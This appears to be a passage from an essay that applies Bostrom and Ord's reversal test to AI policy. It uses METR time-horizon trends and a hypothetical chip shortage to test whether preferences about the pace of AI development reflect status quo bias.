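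The treaty supporter's argument also assumes that the levels of AI capability we have reached are safe. Some dangers take time to appear, in which case going back to a lower level might make us safer. An engineer who has seen a ten-tonne lorry cross an old bridge still sets the weight limit below ten tonnes, to leave a margin. More capable AI might also reduce other risks, such as pandemics, so the supporter has to compare the danger of the next step with the background risk it might remove.

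Transition costs are a weaker defence of the current level. Going back would be expensive because companies have built their work around today's models, and going forward would force workers and schools to adapt again. But Bostrom and Ord's reply about human intelligence, that lasting benefits can outweigh one-time costs, applies here too. Many of these costs also depend on how fast AI improves rather than how capable it eventually becomes. A school that can't cope with a new curriculum every six months may manage one every five years. So transition costs support a slower pace much better than a permanent halt.

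### What changes if we leave AI alone

METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, which would take the best public models from up to 27 hours now to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

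Someone who wants to "leave AI as it is" could therefore mean very different things.

| What she wants to keep | Time horizon after a year | What governments have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level of capability | 27 hours | Stop development everywhere |
| Today's pace | About 270 hours | Slow development down if it would otherwise accelerate |
| The default course | About 270 hours, or more if development accelerates | Nothing new |

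Someone attached to the current state of AI and someone attached to its default course would support opposite policies, and either could claim to be cautious. *The Pacing of the Frontier* suggests that many disagreements about whether to slow AI down come from different expectations of how fast it will improve by default. Someone who expects capability to stay roughly where it is can treat the two kinds of status quo as the same.

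METR's trend seems fairly robust as a description of its own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because systematic errors in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

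AI may be less capable at real work than benchmark trends suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, we may have more time to adapt than METR's trend suggests. But AI inside these companies is still improving, so doing nothing doesn't keep it at its present level.

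### A chip shortage

Applying the double reversal test means imagining that an accident causes a shortage of AI chips and halves the pace of progress. The time horizon would then double every 7.2 months, so after a year it would be about 86 hours instead of 270. A government could restore the old pace by paying for new factories.

Some years later, the shortage is about to end. If the government built the factories, AI will now progress at twice the original pace. If it didn't, progress will return to the original pace. Either way, the government could prolong the shortage by limiting the supply of chips.

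| Pay to restore the old pace? | Prolong the shortage later? | What would explain both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The original pace is about right, or she is attached to it |
| Yes | No | Faster is better |
| No | Yes | Slower is better |
| No | No | Neither change is worth the trouble, or she is attached to the default course |

The test is most useful against someone who says that both faster and slower progress would be bad. If she would pay for the factories during the shortage and accept the doubled pace once it ends, Bostrom and Ord would see a strong case, on the face of it, for building the factories even without a shortage. As with the gene therapy, though, the government has already paid by the time the shortage ends, so she might reasonably accept the faster pace then and still refuse to pay for it if there were no shortage.

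The story may also help people who oppose regulation work out what they object to. Suppose someone would oppose a law that halved the pace of AI but wouldn't spend much to end a shortage with the same effect. Perhaps she objects to governments controlling technology rather than to slower progress. That can be a good reason to oppose the law, but then she can't base her argument on the cures that slower progress would delay.

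Sunstein, Häggström and Bostrom haven't discussed this story, so we have to infer their answers from their other views. Sunstein would probably warn that patients who go without new treatments are easy to overlook because nobody decided to deprive them. If the expected benefits of AI were large and its risks ordinary, he could support paying for the factories and accept the faster pace. But he also supports strong measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, and if he thought AI might cause one, he could favor leaving the shortage alone or even prolonging it.

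Häggström would presumably refuse to pay, because faster development would expose people to a risk they haven't accepted. He might prolong the shortage until developers had shown that the risk was small and voters had agreed to it. His answers would show that he prefers slower progress, not that he is attached to the status quo.

Someone else who favours restraint might say no both times. If she accepts Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm, she may refuse to fund a technology that could kill people and also refuse to keep treatments from the sick. She gives the same answers as someone merely attached to the default course, but for a moral reason. Bostrom and Ord's test concerns only consequences, so it can't distinguish between them.

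Bostrom's answers would depend on when the chip shortage happened. He would often build superintelligence quickly and launch it slowly, so he could favor ending a shortage that came years before the system was ready but prolonging one that came just after, provided researchers still had enough chips to make the system safer. On an impersonal view, he might accept a much longer delay at either stage. Asking about the pace of AI in general, without specifying the stage, misses part of his view.

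### Irreversible launches, sudden jumps and large changes

The reversal test compares a change with its opposite, and the comparison is fairest when we can undo both. After slowing AI development, we can usually speed it up again. But we may be unable to switch off a superintelligence, or to recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Staying at a lower level of AI capability then has option value, so preferring it needn't be status quo bias.

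Another problem with the double test is that it requires a second decision years after the first. If the government restores the old pace and a superintelligence kills everyone before the shortage ends, nobody will be left to make the second decision.

Sudden jumps in AI's effects also cause trouble for the reversal test. A small improvement that let AI build its successors without human help might change the world more than the ten improvements before it. Someone can oppose that improvement without claiming that the present level of AI is better than a slightly lower one, because the levels below the jump may be about equally good.

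It can also be hard to tell which changes are the same size. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So if we ask someone about a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease, we may be comparing a large change with a small one.

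The reversal test is weak against people who reject only large changes, and many proposals about AI would change the pace of development a great deal. A worldwide halt would reduce it to zero, and a crash programme might double it. Someone can think both would be disastrous without believing that the present pace is exactly right.

We would learn more by asking her about a small change, such as the two-week delay that Lifland expects from Anthropic's 14-day wait. If she thinks that this delay would be harmful, and that reaching the same point two weeks early would be harmful too, she has to explain why the present schedule is better than either.
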